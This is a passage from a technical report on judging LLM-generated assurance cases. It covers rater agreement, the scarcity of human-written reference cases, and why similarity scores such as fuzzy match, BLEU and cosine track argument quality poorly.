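A single reviewer's judgments also vary. *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) tested this with 31 master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on trust cases, a kind of assurance case. Each student assessed five small arguments, each with ten sets of ratings already assigned to its premises or supporting arguments. For each set, the students rated the conclusion's acceptability on a four-step scale and their confidence on a six-step scale. They then repeated ten of their 50 assessments.

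A student's first and second answers typically differed by 0.62 to 0.87 steps (root mean square) for acceptability and by 0.84 to 1.03 for confidence, depending on the type of argument. If no acceptability answer moved by more than one step, between 38% and 76% of them changed. Inconsistency alone would make two raters with identical standards differ by about as much.

The true inconsistency may have been greater. Cyra and Górski excluded some students whose answers were clearly illogical and far from the rest of the group's, which left 24 questionnaires. The students also had less to judge than a real reviewer, who must also assess the evidence. But they were beginners, and experienced assessors might be more consistent.

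The larger samples of expert ratings are of other kinds of argument. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality and found individual ratings in only 24. They calculated agreement on 304 online debate arguments that experts, students and paid crowd workers had all rated. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, works with any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

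| Raters | Cogency | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.372 | 0.443 |
| Students | 0.230 | 0.233 |
| Crowd workers | 0.099 | 0.140 |
| Experts and students together | 0.114 | 0.126 |

An argument is cogent here if its premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion. A reviewer of an assurance case has to make a similar judgement. The three experts developed the rating criteria themselves, yet their alpha for cogency was below 0.4. Assurance experts may agree more than these three did, because debates about public controversies probably divide people more than an argument about a timer does. But assurance experts also have to judge much longer arguments, which gives them more to disagree about.

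The last row shows that experts and students together agreed less than either group did alone, which suggests that the groups apply different standards. This matters for studies that mix raters, such as the one by Sivakumar and colleagues, whose panel had two students and a faculty member.

### Errors, standards and ambiguity

A low agreement figure doesn't show what to fix. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They identify five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. These can look the same in the results but need different remedies.

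**Error** is the simplest to deal with. A rater might give Swapped a good score because they didn't notice that the proof about the software is under the timer goal. Once someone points this out, the rater will want to change the score. Reviewer A made the opposite mistake with the waste repository, flagging reasoning that both reviewers later accepted as valid. Training reduces such errors, and a second look catches some of the rest.

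Researchers in other fields have asked raters to review their earlier judgments. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) had four people judge whether one sentence follows from the other in 500 pairs, and write a one-sentence explanation for every label. The same people later judged whether the explanations were valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses these data, adds that the second round came two months later and was blinded. A rater who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably found a mistake, while one who accepts both their own explanation and a colleague's conflicting one has found a case with more than one defensible answer.

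This kind of checking can remove a lot of apparent disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors, their answers were identical or compatible for at least 72% of comments on every question. Raters of assurance cases could do the same by writing a sentence to explain why they marked down each element, such as "nobody has shown that this certificate exists".

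Disagreements caused by **differing standards** remain when raters look again. The human-written X-ray case, for example, omits the claim that software "operating as intended" can't deliver too high a dose. Two raters may both notice this and score it differently without either making a mistake, because a rater who shares Rushby's view that reasoning steps should be deductive will mark it down more than one who accepts inductive steps.

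If raters are meant to apply one standard, the remedy is an anchored scale, which describes each score and gives an example. The reasonability scale has only labels such as "mostly reasonable" and "moderately reasonable". An anchor for 3 might be "relevant to this system, but cites a document that nothing in the input mentions". Raters can then try the scale on a few cases and discuss the results before the real scoring starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 pilot items to find unclear rules before five people labelled each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper treats as a sign of clear guidelines. This is weak evidence, because with five equally common labels, people choosing at random would all differ only 3.8% of the time.

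Expert raters sometimes disagree because they have good reason to apply different standards. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a project in which a system's developer and its future operator argued over the same assurance case. The operator kept asking for more evidence, sometimes almost more than the developer could produce, and the system's owner often had to mediate. The operator would have to live with a badly developed system, so its demanding standard was reasonable. A study with such raters should report their scores separately, because an average would represent neither view.

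**Ambiguity** can be in the instructions or in the argument. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out that vague instructions can make people disagree even when the item is clear, and that clearer instructions can fix this. Clearer instructions can't fix "Testing results" in the X-ray case, which doesn't say whether the machine passed. A rater who assumes that it passed will give a higher score than one who doesn't. The right response is to ask the author or, if there is none, to report the range of scores and the readings behind them. For a generated case, that range is also a finding about the quality of the text.

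Adding raters helps most with random inconsistency. If their errors are independent, the average of four ratings has half the random error of one. More raters also make it easier to estimate how widely standards vary. They probably find more faults too, since the faults found by Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers overlapped little. But adding raters doesn't remove a shared bias. Harvey and colleagues stress that people can agree because they misunderstand a concept in the same way. If everyone in a research group accepts "Compliance certification documents" as evidence without asking whether the documents exist, adding raters from that group will only make the wrong score look more reliable.

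In ordinary safety work, reviewers tend to discuss a case with one another. One practitioner in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) considered a "big open discussion" between several reviewers and the case's authors the best way to gain confidence in it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two people checked the logic of separate branches and then critiqued each other's work. Both practices are good ways to find mistakes, but neither by itself produces independent judgments of the same argument. Researchers can get both discussion and independent judgments with almost no extra work by recording each rater's scores before the meeting and publishing them alongside the agreed ones.

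## The shortage of reference cases to compare against

Ratings of similarity and reasonability, like most automatic scores, depend on a human-written reference case, and researchers have very few of these. Sivakumar points out that a company that publishes a full safety case may show competitors how its system works and attackers where it is weak. Writing a case for research is slow. Sivakumar gives the example of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, whose project took about two years. Odu and colleagues asked some developers of assurance cases for full ones, an approach they describe as "usually fruitless".

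Size is another obstacle. Publishing only the 500 pages of the air traffic control case would let outsiders compare wording but not check whether the evidence supports the claims. Publishing the evidence would also require clearing about 400 supporting documents for release. If each document independently had a 99% chance of being cleared, the chance of clearing them all would be about 2%.

The reference cases in studies of generated cases are tiny by comparison, and each would fit on a page or two. The X-ray case has 9 elements, the tyre-noise case has 14, and the five that Odu and colleagues collected have 23 to 27 each.

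Researchers do sometimes obtain real cases. Greenwell and colleagues searched three for fallacies, and Google DeepMind published its case about scheming. But reviewers found faults in all four, so they would be awkward standards for judging other cases.

### What is publicly available

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) combines the public data from three earlier studies.

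| Source | Written by | Cases | Average elements | Average links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone safety trees | People | 39 | 28.25 | 27.27 |
| GPT-4 study (X-ray machine and tyre noise) | People | 2 | 11.50 | 10.50 |
| GPT-4 study | Language model | 32 | 16.15 | 15.10 |
| Pattern study by Odu and colleagues | People | 5 | 24.20 | 22.40 |
| Pattern study by Odu and colleagues | Language model | 185 | 17.14 | 16.40 |

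The 39 drone trees are less varied than one would expect from their number, because each argues for a single requirement and all come from one dataset. They also use a different format from GSN. The seven human-written GSN cases contain about 144 elements in total, which is less than a third of the number of pages in the air traffic control case.

Generated cases outnumber human-written ones by 217 to 46, but they don't cover many systems either. The 32 from the GPT-4 study are repeated attempts at the same two cases. The original datasets contained the text of the generated elements but not the links between them, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer the links. Anyone who uses these data to study how language models structure an argument is therefore partly studying links that GPT-4o inferred.

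No larger public collection of human-written cases seems to have appeared since. In November 2025, Yu and colleagues were still using five GSN cases from the literature, four for language models to review and one as an example in the prompt.

### Where the references come from

Calling a reference case "ground truth" gives it more authority than it usually deserves. Duan and colleagues used the X-ray case in their paper on confidence because they needed an argument small enough to attach numbers to, and it served that purpose well. They weren't offering it as a model of how to argue that an X-ray machine is safe.

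Odu and colleagues began with 92 papers on assurance case patterns and selected five that contained both a pattern and a case made from it. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can fill in a pattern. But those cases were written to demonstrate the patterns, and no regulator had to rely on them to approve a system.

Some of the cases also needed repairs. Two had duplicate identifiers, which Odu and colleagues renumbered. The source paper for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, printed only part of the case to save space. Odu and colleagues completed the rest by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu" in four of the 24 elements. A language model given the same pattern can get those four right by making the same replacement, so they test almost nothing.

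### Writing a new reference for Baidu Apollo

Researchers who can't find a suitable reference case can write one. Odu, Belle and Wang did this in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025) for trajectory prediction, the part of Baidu's open-source self-driving system that estimates where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go next. They worked from the public code and published papers, and followed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components.

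They first listed five functions of the component and put the word "wrongly" in front of each to get five malfunctions, such as wrongly predicting the future position of an obstacle. They derived four safety goals from these malfunctions and seven driving scenarios, then filled in the argument patterns for three of AMLAS's six stages: scope, safety requirements and deployment. They left out the stages on training data, model training and model verification, which are central to whether a learned component is safe.

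Two authors reviewed the draft on nine criteria, including clarity, well-formedness and the presence of defeaters, scoring each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Their average scores were 1.33 and 1.22, and Kendall's tau between their ratings was 0.44. They discussed their differences and revised the case, which then had 38 elements, including 15 goals, 6 strategies and 5 solutions. Odu reports in a master's thesis that learning about the system and writing the case took about two months.

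The resulting case is larger than the earlier references and concerns a real system, but it has its own problems. It requires the component to predict the future positions of pedestrians and cars with an average error of 0.001 metres, even though drivers may not yet have decided what to do. Its description of the operating environment assumes that all obstacles act independently, although drivers brake when the car in front brakes. The researchers had no driving or simulation data and assumed that nobody had observed any erroneous behaviour. These problems would not necessarily lower a score for clarity or well-formedness. The researchers acknowledge that the experts who developed Apollo had not reviewed the case.

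They then asked GPT-4o to write a case for the same component, five times with each of two prompts. The full prompt contained the argument pattern, rules for reading it, an explanation of GSN, a worked example from another system and information about Apollo. The bare prompt asked only for a safety case in GSN. The table gives the average similarity to the reference on three measures, each running from 0 to 1 here.

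| Measure | Full prompt | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (in fact a fuzzy string comparison) | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The full prompt included information about Apollo that the researchers had produced while writing the reference, and the same pattern they had used to write it. GPT-4o therefore had the template and many of the facts that went into the reference, so it is unsurprising that the results were more similar. Odu and colleagues name the material about Apollo as one probable reason for the difference.

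The score of the pattern with its blanks empty would have been a useful baseline. If the unfilled pattern scored 0.7 for cosine similarity, a result of 0.82 would be weak evidence of GPT-4o's ability. The low scores for the bare prompt are also hard to interpret, because a good argument that followed a different pattern would score badly too.

In the individual scores reported in the thesis, exact match with the full prompt ranged from 0.28 to 0.56 across the five runs. The researchers still considered the runs consistent because the means and medians were close.

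One of the study's research questions was whether a language model can outperform human experts at writing a safety case. The study's design could not have shown that it can, because an exact copy of the experts' case gets the highest possible score.

### The objections from NASA

Graydon and Lehman's survey covers 14 works on language models and assurance arguments: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven propose generating arguments or parts of them, six propose generating defeaters, and four propose translating parts of an argument into a formal language, with some overlap. Only eight describe a study of whether their proposal works.

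Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three kinds, and some belong to more than one. Four works include a knowledge check, which asks a model questions about the notation, such as the 19 that Sivakumar and colleagues put to GPT-4. Six include a replication check, which tests whether a model can reproduce something a person wrote, such as part of an argument or a list of defeaters. The third kind compares models or prompts, usually by checking which output is closest to the human version.

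They object to the quizzes because the answers are in manuals on the internet. They also think the quizzes confuse an argument with its notation, which they compare to mistaking a picture of an aeroplane for an aeroplane. Someone can know that a strategy is drawn as a parallelogram without being able to tell a good strategy from a bad one.

Graydon and Lehman make two objections to replication checks. First, the models may have seen the answers, because the examples came from papers published before their training data ended. Second, the examples are small academic ones that leave out much of what real safety assurance involves. Graydon and Lehman point to the aviation industry's standards for developing aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware. They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain.

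The concern about memorisation is reasonable, but memorisation can't explain every result. The X-ray case appeared in 2016, so GPT-4 could have seen it, yet GPT-4's attempts averaged only 3.38 for similarity on a scale where 1 is best. It evidently didn't recite the reference from memory. Memorisation is a bigger concern when scores are high, or when a study compares models or systems. A model might do better on ACAS Xu than on an infusion pump because the ACAS Xu paper was easier to find online, and the scores wouldn't show this.

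Odu and colleagues had already raised the problem in December 2024, five months before the date on Graydon and Lehman's slides. They acknowledge that both of their models had training data running into 2023 and that all their references were older. To address this, they rewrote the patterns as logical rules, in a format that could not have been in either model's training data. This makes the question harder to match to the training data, but the expected output is still the published case in ordinary structured prose, and the prompts that included facts about the system took them from the same papers. A model that had memorised the case could therefore still use it. Odu and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they also plan to test their approach on newer industry data that may not be public.

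The Apollo reference is better for testing GPT-4o, because the model's training data ended before the researchers wrote it. But they published the case online, so later models may have trained on it.

The objection about toy examples is harder to answer. Someone writing a 24-element case can keep the whole argument in view, while a team writing a 500-page case has to keep hundreds of claims consistent with hundreds of documents that other people keep revising. Success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second. Graydon and Lehman's conclusion is about the evidence, though, and the studies they surveyed used models that are now old. Current models may be able to write a full case, but comparing their output with a nine-element case about an X-ray machine couldn't establish this.

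### One reference, many good arguments

Even if researchers had a large, unpublished reference case for a real system, comparing a generated case with it would be a weak test, because there are many ways to argue that a system is safe.

The X-ray case argues over causes: the software works, the timer works, and so nothing can cause overradiation. Another author might start from the physics. The dose from a scan can't exceed the highest dose rate multiplied by the length of the exposure. So if the machine never exceeds a rate R, and never stays on for longer than a time T, then

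(RATE ≤ R AND TIME ≤ T) IMPLIES DOSE ≤ R × T,

and the designers can choose R and T so that R × T is within the permitted dose.

This top step is better than the one in the reference. It is deductive, as Rushby recommends, and it doesn't need a complete list of causes. It also avoids the assumption that software "operating as intended" never delivers too high a dose. The author still has to show that nothing can push the rate above R or keep the beam on for longer than T, but it is now clear what the evidence has to establish.

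A comparison with the reference would penalise this case heavily because the case has no goal about the software as a whole, uses a different strategy, and contains much new wording. A near copy of the reference would score almost full marks despite having the same gap. Similarity therefore can't distinguish a case that is better than the reference from one that is worse, since both differ from it.

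Something similar happened with the underwater robot BlueROV2. The human-written reference has three goals of one type and leaves two of them undeveloped, meaning not yet supported. GPT-4o developed both and produced 42 elements, compared with 24 in the reference. Even if it had reproduced all 24, 18 of its elements would have had no counterpart. Odu and colleagues explain the difference in size partly by the pattern, which lets an author repeat certain goals but doesn't specify how many times. GPT-4 Turbo wrote only one goal of the type that appears three times in the reference, which the pattern also allows.

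The reference ends before the points that GPT-4o's extra branches cover, so comparing against it can't show whether those branches filled a real gap or relied on evidence that GPT-4o invented.

### Ways around the shortage

One option is to write **several references** for the same system. A generated case could then get credit for resembling any of them. If sound arguments for a system come in n equally common shapes, and k people each write one independently, the chance that at least one of them has the same shape as a new sound case is

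1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

If an argument can take ten possible shapes, one reference gives a 10% chance of a match and five references give 41%. The Apollo case took two months, so at that rate five references would take ten months of work and still miss most of the alternatives.

Even one more reference case would let researchers score two human-written cases against each other, which would supply the human baseline that the GPT-4 study lacked. If its writer worked from the same pattern and information as the model, the comparison would also help answer Graydon and Lehman's question of whether a language model does any better than a person with a good set of patterns.

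**Planted faults** avoid the need to agree on the best argument. Researchers take a case, damage it in a known way and check whether a measure gives the damaged version a lower score. Swapped and Gapped are examples. Two experts who would write different X-ray cases can still agree that moving the software proof under the timer makes the original worse. The method also takes little effort, since a single case can yield dozens of damaged versions.

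Planting faults in an existing case tests measures and reviewers, not the models that write the cases. The results also depend on which faults researchers think to plant. A measure might catch every missing branch and still accept a certificate that doesn't exist. The original case will also have faults that nobody planted, so researchers have to check each unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

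Unpublished test sets deal with memorisation, and may be more acceptable to companies than publication. A company could keep its safety case and supporting documents on its own computers, run a model there, and release only the scores. But outsiders, who can find problems like the Apollo requirement of one millimetre, couldn't check whether the reference was any good. A compromise would be to publish part of the set as a sample and replace the hidden part from time to time.

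*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) shows that research on private documents is practical. The researchers worked with Catalink, a small company in Cyprus that makes a wildfire monitoring system. The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to show that its product meets certain cybersecurity requirements. A language model searched the company's documents and wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven of these requirements. The model ran locally, so the documents never went to an outside provider.

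The researchers had no human-written case to compare the generated cases with, so they counted how many of their pieces of evidence referred to a source. They found that 307 of 356 did (86%). They state that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. Still, similarity to a reference case would not show whether evidence can be traced to a source, and the company can look into the 49 items that have none.

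They also tried a **synthetic corpus**, a collection of generated cases used in place of scarce human-written ones. They used 40 of the generated cases to train a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. Each link in a case became an example of support, and pairing a statement with an unrelated claim gave an example of no support. This produced about 2,700 pairs in the simpler of two versions and 4,200 in the other. The unrelated pairs are much like Swapped, produced automatically and in bulk.

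The first kind is the weak point because it assumes that every link the generator drew is good. If the generator often treats training records as proof that operators follow procedures, the smaller model learns to accept that inference. A synthetic corpus is also a poor substitute for human-written references, because a new model would score well by reproducing the old model's patterns. Those patterns are distinctive enough that Ikhwantri and Marijan could train a program to tell generated cases from human-written ones with high accuracy.

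Ikhwantri and colleagues reduced this risk by testing the smaller model on real records from an independent auditor, covering three requirements that were not in the training data. It reached an accuracy of 0.88, while a model trained on the few real records available generalised poorly. But the test had only 24 pairs in the simpler version and 30 in the other. An accuracy of 0.88 is consistent with 21 correct answers out of 24, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. The training cases and the audit records also concern the same product, so the test does not show whether a model trained on one company's generated cases could judge another's.

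## Scoring by similarity to a reference text

Once researchers have a reference case, a program can compare any number of generated cases with it in seconds. Studies of generated assurance cases have used fuzzy string match, BLEU and cosine similarity for this. All three compare the wording of two texts without checking the system, its test reports or the steps of the argument, so a high score suggests a good argument only if similar wording goes with similar reasoning.

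### Three ways to compare two texts

**Fuzzy string match** compares characters. The program finds the longest stretch of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search in what remains on either side of it. If M is the total number of matched characters and T is the number of characters in both texts together, then

fuzzy match = 2M / T.

Identical texts score 1. This is the measure that Odu and colleagues call "exact match".

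**BLEU**, which comes from research on machine translation, compares sequences of words. Let p1 be the proportion of words in the generated text that also occur in the reference, p2 the same proportion for pairs of neighbouring words, and p3 and p4 the proportions for runs of three and four. A word counts as matched only as often as it occurs in the reference. Then

BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4),

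where B penalises short texts. If the generated text has c words and the reference has r, B is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

**Cosine similarity** first turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. For two vectors u and v,

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The simplest vector has one entry for each word, containing the number of times the word occurs. Alternatively, a neural network can produce an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more that is supposed to represent the text's meaning. Both methods go by the name "cosine similarity" in published tables, although they can give very different results.

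An example case in the paper by Sivakumar and colleagues contains the goal "Hazard H1 has been eliminated". Here is how three other sentences score against that goal.

| Generated sentence | Fuzzy match | BLEU | Cosine (word counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard H1 has not been eliminated | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Hazard H2 has been eliminated | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| The H1 danger is no longer present | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

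The first sentence contradicts the reference, and the second is about a different hazard. All three measures rank the third sentence last, even though it is the only one that means the same as the reference.

The contradiction has six words, five of which make up the whole reference, so its cosine is 5 / √(5 × 6), or 0.91. The paraphrase has seven words and shares only "H1", so its cosine is 1 / √(5 × 7), or 0.17. For BLEU, the contradiction's four proportions are 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3. The zero would make the whole score zero, so SacreBLEU, a common program for computing BLEU, replaces it with a small number, in this case 1/6.

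In a longer text, a contradiction lowers the score even less. If someone changes the top goal of the X-ray case to "All causes of overradiation have not been eliminated", the whole case still has a word-count cosine of 0.99 with the original.

The altered X-ray cases show the same problem in whole arguments. The table below also includes a harmless change, which only moves the timer branch before the software branch. The scored texts have one element per line and no identifiers such as G1.

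| Version of the X-ray case | Fuzzy match | BLEU | Cosine (word counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches in the other order | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Swapped (evidence under the wrong goals) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Gapped (no timer branch) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Swapped contains exactly the same words as the original, so its word-count cosine is 1. Reworded makes the original argument in different words. Its word-count cosine is 0.10, all of which comes from the word "of", and its BLEU score is about 0.01. Fuzzy match scores both damaged cases higher than Reworded.

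### Two models, nine prompts and 370 cases

The largest set of similarity scores for generated cases comes from Odu and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in an argument pattern. They tested the models on five systems: ACAS Xu, BlueROV2, the GPCA infusion pump, an instant messaging server, and a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease from eye scans.

The experiment used nine prompts. The first was a plain request, such as to create a security case for ACAS Xu and display it as a tree. The other eight included the pattern, written as logical rules, and an explanation of how to read those rules. They covered every combination of three optional additions: a worked example, a general explanation of GSN, and facts about the system. The worked example was the DeepMind case, which left four systems to test.

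Each model answered each prompt five times for each system. This produced 50 cases from the plain request, which covered all five systems, and 320 from the other prompts.

The plain request scored very low. Its best median over five runs was 0.05 for fuzzy match, 0.03 for BLEU and 0.23 for cosine. With this request, GPT-4o's median fuzzy match for ACAS Xu was 0.04. It rose to 0.82 when the prompt included the pattern and its reading rules, but no example, no explanation of GSN and no facts about ACAS Xu.

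A fuzzy match of 0.04 is surprisingly low for two English texts about the same aircraft system, since even the short paraphrase above scored 0.35. The software may be partly responsible. The researchers used the Python library FuzzyWuzzy, which relies on Python's standard text comparison unless a faster add-on is installed. In texts of 200 characters or more, that comparison does not start a match at any character that makes up more than about 1% of the text. In a full assurance case, this excludes most of the lower-case alphabet. Two texts with different wording can then score much lower than the formula suggests, while near copies still score well.

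GPT-4o had the higher median in 74 of the 96 comparisons between the models, GPT-4 Turbo had the higher median in 16, and they tied in 6. Odu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is better at the task. That may be true, but the comparisons are not independent, because three measures scored the same text and each case therefore contributes to three comparisons. Some of the medians also differ by only 0.01.

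The researchers attribute the low scores for the infusion pump and the messaging server mainly to patterns that don't specify how many times to repeat a goal. A model loses points if it chooses a different number from the reference's author. They also mention the number of blanks, but this doesn't explain the messaging server's low scores. Its pattern has 9 blanks, one fewer than the pattern for ACAS Xu, which had some of the highest scores.

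A difference in length from the reference is enough to limit a case's score. For BlueROV2, the reference had 24 elements and GPT-4o's case had 42. Even if GPT-4o's case had contained perfect copies of all 24, and all elements were equally long, its fuzzy match score could not have exceeded 2 × 24 / (24 + 42), or 0.73. GPT-4 Turbo's case had 18 elements and could have reached 0.86 if all of them had been perfect copies. A model that leaves out six elements can therefore score higher than one that reproduces the whole reference and adds to it.

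### How much of the score is copied template?

GPT-4o probably scored 0.82 for ACAS Xu because most of the reference's text is already in the pattern, and GPT-4o copied it. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can write a security case without being told anything about the system.

The table compares GPT-4o's medians for the prompt that had only the pattern and its reading rules with those for the prompt that had everything.

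| System | Fuzzy, pattern only | Fuzzy, everything | BLEU, pattern only | BLEU, everything | Cosine, pattern only | Cosine, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| GPCA | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| IM Software | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

For all four systems, the fuzzy match was higher when GPT-4o was given less information. More broadly, GPT-4o's median fuzzy match averaged 0.49 across the four prompts with facts about the system and 0.51 across the four without them. Odu and colleagues report that adding facts improved the results on all three measures, but for GPT-4o it improved only BLEU and cosine. Fuzzy match has a serious problem as a measure of quality because it doesn't improve when the model is given facts about the system.

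The reason is probably that a blank takes up far fewer characters than the fixed wording around it. For example, if a pattern contains "Hazard {X} has been eliminated" and the reference contains "Hazard H1 has been eliminated", the unfilled line already has a fuzzy match of 0.92. Filling the blank with the wrong hazard, H2, raises the score to 0.97.

The **unfilled template**, the baseline that the Apollo study lacked, would be just as useful here. If the template scores b and a generated case scores s, then

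gain = (s − b) / (1 − b)

is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. With b = 0.80, a score of 0.82 is a gain of 10%. With b = 0.40, it is a gain of 70%. The calculation needs no new experiments, since Odu and colleagues have made the study's resources public.

The scores for the pattern-only prompt give a rough idea of how this would change the results. With those cosines as b and the cosines for the full prompt as s, the gain is 74% for the infusion pump, 71% for BlueROV2, 47% for ACAS Xu and 35% for the messaging server. The infusion pump moves from third place to first. Its pattern has 21 blanks, so the facts had more to improve. The pattern-only scores are only a stand-in for the real baseline, because GPT-4o could have filled some blanks from what it had learned in training. The gains also don't rank the cases by quality.

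A second useful baseline would be a short script that replaces each blank with the most obvious entry from a list of facts. Graydon and Lehman argue that an automated method should be at least as effective as the relevant alternatives, and search-and-replace is the simplest alternative to a language model. The script would get at least four elements of the ACAS Xu case exactly right, because the researchers filled those in by search-and-replace.

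### Setting the scores beside human ratings

Two of the researchers rated 40 cases for reasonability, all from the prompt that included the worked example and the facts but not the explanation of GSN. In the table, each similarity score is the average of the two models' medians for that prompt, and the rating is the average of the two raters' scores, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| System | Fuzzy match | BLEU | Cosine | Reasonability |
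|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 2.15 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 2.90 |
| IM Software | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 3.15 |
| GPCA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 3.40 |

Fuzzy match scores differ most from the raters' judgments for BlueROV2 and the messaging server. GPT-4o's fuzzy match was 0.80 for BlueROV2 and 0.10 for the messaging server, yet the raters considered the two sets of cases about equally reasonable.

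Both scores can be right, because reasonability concerns elements that are absent from the reference. A case could share no wording with the reference and still be entirely reasonable. Fuzzy match is therefore not a substitute for asking the raters.

BLEU and cosine match the raters' ranking of the four systems more closely than the third measure does. BLEU gives the same order, and cosine does too, apart from a tie at the top. All three measures also score GPT-4o's cases higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo's, as the raters did. This agreement is the study's best evidence that similarity scores track something people care about.

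This is still weak evidence, because four systems can be ranked in only 24 ways and BLEU separates the bottom two by only 0.01. The systems also differ in how much of the reference comes from the pattern, which may affect both kinds of score. A more useful test would compare the ten cases for a single system to see whether those with higher cosine similarity also have better ratings, since a developer needs to choose between drafts of the same case rather than learn whether infusion pumps are harder than aircraft.

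Sivakumar and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because their raters judged similarity to the reference, which the cosine is supposed to measure. They calculated the cosines from embeddings produced by BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In the human ratings, 1 is again the best score.

| Prompt included | Human rating, tyre noise | Cosine, tyre noise | Human rating, X-ray | Cosine, X-ray |
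|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither facts nor GSN rules | 3.5 | 0.900 | 3.5 | 0.867 |
| Facts about the system | 2.8 | 0.880 | 3 | 0.902 |
| GSN rules and an example | 3.25 | 0.897 | 3.5 | 0.817 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.895 | 3.5 | 0.895 |

For tyre noise, the prompt whose cases people rated least like the reference had the highest cosine similarity. The rankings by cosine similarity and by human rating agreed on the order of only one of the six pairs of prompts, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.67. For the X-ray machine, the same prompt came first in both rankings. The other three prompts tied in the human ratings, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.817 to 0.895.

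With four prompts per system, a tau of −0.67 is weak evidence that the cosine tends to fall as the raters' scores rise. The sizes of the differences are more informative. For tyre noise, the raters' averages differ by a full point on a five-point scale but the cosines differ by 0.02, so the cosine hardly reflects the improvement the raters saw when the prompt included facts about the system.

Sivakumar and colleagues noticed that the cosine similarities were high while the human ratings were middling. They suggest that cosine similarity captures the meaning of the text but not whether its structure is correct. This explains part of the gap, and Swapped is an extreme example. But they assume that 0.89 is a high score for this method, and the paper doesn't report what two unrelated safety cases would score.

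### From 0.89 to 0.04 for the same cases

Sivakumar and colleagues reported cosine similarities of 0.89 for tyre noise and 0.87 for the X-ray machine. Ikhwantri and Marijan later compared the generated cases from this study with their references and reported an average of 0.042.

The texts appear to be the same, because the number of cases and the average reference length match. Ikhwantri and Marijan say GPT-4o generated the cases, but this seems to be a mislabelling, since GPT-4 wrote them. The links they had GPT-4o infer shouldn't affect a comparison of the text.

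The same thing happened to the cases from the pattern study, for which Ikhwantri and Marijan report 0.105. They have 185 of these, exactly the number that GPT-4o wrote (25 from the plain request and 160 from the other prompts). If we treat the published medians as averages, Odu and colleagues' own cosines for those 185 cases average at least 0.6.

The differences must therefore come from the calculation. Sivakumar and colleagues turned each whole case into one BERT vector and compared the vectors. Odu and colleagues also compared whole cases, but used word counts weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that occur in fewer of the texts. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared cases element by element as part of a method for matching their structure. Their paper doesn't specify how they turned the elements into vectors or which pairs of elements the average covers.

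The choice of pairs could account for much of the gap. When the X-ray case is compared with itself using word counts, the average cosine is 1 if each element is paired only with its own copy. If the average covers all 81 combinations of nine elements with nine, it is 0.20, because most pairs, such as "Fault tree analysis" and "Software operating as intended", have no words in common. A generated case with its own wording would score lower still. It isn't clear from the paper whether this happened, but Ikhwantri and Marijan have published their code, so other researchers can check.

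Without these details, a reader who saw only one of the scores would conclude from 0.89 that GPT-4 had nearly reproduced the references, or from 0.04 that it had written about something else.

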